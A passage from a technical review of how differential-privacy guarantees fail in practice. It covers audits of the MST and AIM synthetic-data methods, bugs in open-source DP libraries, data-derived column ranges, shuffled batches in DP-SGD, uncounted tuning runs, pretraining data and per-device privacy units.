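At smaller ε, earlier audits of MST had found no leakage, even with access to the model. Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026), in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, got much closer to the theoretical limit. Their dataset contained ten identical records, $(0, 0, 0)$, and the canary, $(1, 1, 1)$, differed from them in every column. They trained 10,000 models, half with the canary, and gave the attacker the synthetic rows and the noisy counts. The guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ at $\delta = 10^{-2}$ implied $\mu = 0.45$, and the attack demonstrated a $\mu$ of at least 0.43.

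Such a close match is good evidence that the software adds the right amount of noise to its counts. But in the main test, the auditors measured only single columns and switched off the step that chooses which columns to combine. Without that step, MST and AIM are the same program. Further tests included combinations of two and three columns, but the auditors fixed those combinations in advance. The audit therefore did not test the choosing step, which uses the exponential mechanism and is one of the more complicated parts of either method.

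### Errors in software libraries

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks inside programs instead of attacking their outputs. The tool runs a program on one dataset and records every noisy result. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset but feeds it the same noisy results. Code that is supposed to depend only on those results should behave identically in both runs. If it doesn't, private data have leaked into it. The tool also checks whether the quantities that receive noise differ between the two runs by more than their declared sensitivity.

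They tested 12 open-source libraries and count 13 privacy violations. The table shows some of them.

| Library and task | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | Calculates a sensitivity from a column's lower limit and ignores the upper one | With a lower limit of zero, the program may add no noise |
| SmartNoise, covariance | Limits extreme values, then uses the original values anyway | One outlier can have almost unlimited influence |
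| Synthcity, PrivBayes | Uses a noise formula that gives zero at certain settings | The program releases exact values |
| MOSTLY AI, numerical columns | Runs two noisy steps but counts the cost of one | The true cost can be $2\varepsilon$ |
| Opacus, DP-SGD | Uses the exact number of records to scale its updates | The model can reveal whether a small dataset contains one more record |

Some errors are much more serious than others. If the noise is missing, the guarantee fails, while the Opacus problem matters little for a large dataset. One error, in SmartNoise SQL, only made the accounting too cautious. The tool found no violations in the tested parts of OpenDP, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy and PipelineDP, or in the Private-PGM library's versions of MST and AIM. Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so this list of errors is probably incomplete.

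None of these mistakes involves difficult mathematics, so a hospital is usually better off using a well-tested library than writing its own code, though several popular libraries are among the faulty ones.

### Column ranges taken from the private data

Generators of tabular data need the smallest and largest possible value in each column. Many programs take these from the real records, which can expose whoever has the most extreme value, such as the patient with the longest hospital stay.

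Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, tested this on a dataset of wines. The target wine had values of 289 and 440 in two columns where no other wine exceeded 146.5 and 366.5. When MST or PrivBayes took the ranges from the data, the attack was almost always right, even though the generator's nominal ε was 1. When the ranges came from outside or from a differentially private estimate, the attack did no better than guessing in all but one case. It also did little better than guessing against an unusual wine whose values lay within the other wines' ranges, so its success came mostly from detecting the ranges.

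Estimating the ranges privately reduces the usefulness of the synthetic data by 2.5% to 8% on average, according to *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025). Taking the ranges from a public codebook, such as a census form's list of permitted answers, avoids this loss.

Cebere and colleagues found the same fault in dpmm, the library used in the 2026 audit. Its version of AIM reads the ranges from the private data if the user doesn't supply them. The auditors wrote that they knew of no violations in dpmm. They must have used fixed ranges, because their canary would otherwise have been obvious. An organisation can therefore run an audited program and still get no valid guarantee if it leaves the ranges blank.

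### Sampling that differs from the analysis

DP-SGD's usual privacy calculation assumes each record enters each batch independently at random. Many engineers instead shuffle the dataset once per pass and split it into equal-sized batches, because this is faster. Each record then appears exactly once per pass, which removes some of the uncertainty that amplification by sampling relies on.

Engineers often shuffle the training data but report the ε for independent sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that the gap between the reported and actual ε can be substantial, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to training with several passes over the data. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tested for the gap by attacking a small image classifier trained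 with a claimed ε of 1. With batches of 100 records, the attack showed that ε was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, it showed only that ε was at least 0.96, which is consistent with the claim.

Some engineers shuffle only part of the data at a time, or form the batches first and then shuffle their order. Attacks on the second shortcut showed that a claimed ε of 0.1 was actually at least 1.0. These attacks required strong access, including the ability to insert gradients during training, so an outsider would probably learn less. But the guarantee is supposed to hold even against attackers with that access. Chua, Kumar and colleagues also describe a way to do independent sampling on large datasets with many machines in parallel, which removes the main reason for shuffling.

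### Tuning runs left out of the total

Choosing the best of several private models uses the private data again, so the trial runs count towards the total privacy loss. If each of 100 runs guarantees $\varepsilon = 1$, basic composition gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 100.

Some methods greatly reduce this privacy loss. One runs training a random number of times and releases only the best model, which keeps the total privacy loss at $3\varepsilon$ if each run has pure ε-differential privacy, according to *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025). Ponomareva and colleagues describe versions whose privacy loss grows logarithmically, or more slowly, with the number of runs. In 2023 they still considered private tuning to be at an early stage.

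Choosing one model can triple ε even when the other models stay secret. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) examines whether this increase is real and describes a case in which the actual privacy loss nearly reaches the predicted one, so the increase isn't merely a product of loose analysis. Engineers can avoid it by tuning on public data or by using methods that set the learning rate and clipping bound automatically in a single run. Otherwise, *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) suggests reporting ε both with and without tuning. Many papers report only the smaller figure, which leaves out tuning.

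### Pretraining data outside the guarantee

A stated guarantee can be true but misleading if it covers only the fine-tuning records. Suppose a woman wrote about her illness on a public forum, and a language model memorised the post during pretraining. A hospital could fine-tune that model with a very small ε and still generate synthetic notes that repeat her words. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore advise organisations to find out what went into every component of a generative model before relying on it.

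As with the chest X-rays, pretraining accounts for much of the accuracy in the best-known results. Gomez and colleagues reproduce a comparison on the CIFAR-10 photographs. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a classifier trained from scratch was right 56.8% of the time, compared with 94.7% for one pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet contains many pictures of the same kinds of object, so the pretrained classifier had little left to learn from private training.

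Pretraining data described as "public" is also not always available to the public. The same comparison includes a model that reached 84.4% on ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 1$ after pretraining on JFT-4B, an internal Google collection of about four billion images. The stated $\varepsilon$ does not protect the people in those images, and outsiders cannot check who they are.

### A privacy unit smaller than a person

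McMahan and Thakurta state that the guarantee for Google's Spanish keyboard covers each device separately. For someone who types on two phones, μ can therefore be as high as 2.55 instead of 1.27, which raises the maximum detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 15% to 59%.

A guarantee for each document protects a person less than the same guarantee for each phone, because most people have few phones but may appear in hundreds of documents. Kulynych and colleagues note that privacy guarantees for language models trained on web text often cover only single documents, because nobody can reliably find everything that concerns one person. At $\mu = 0.5$ per document, an attacker who allows 1% false positives can detect that a given document was used in training at most 3.4% of the time. For a person with ten such documents, $\mu$ can reach 5, which raises the limit to 99.6%.
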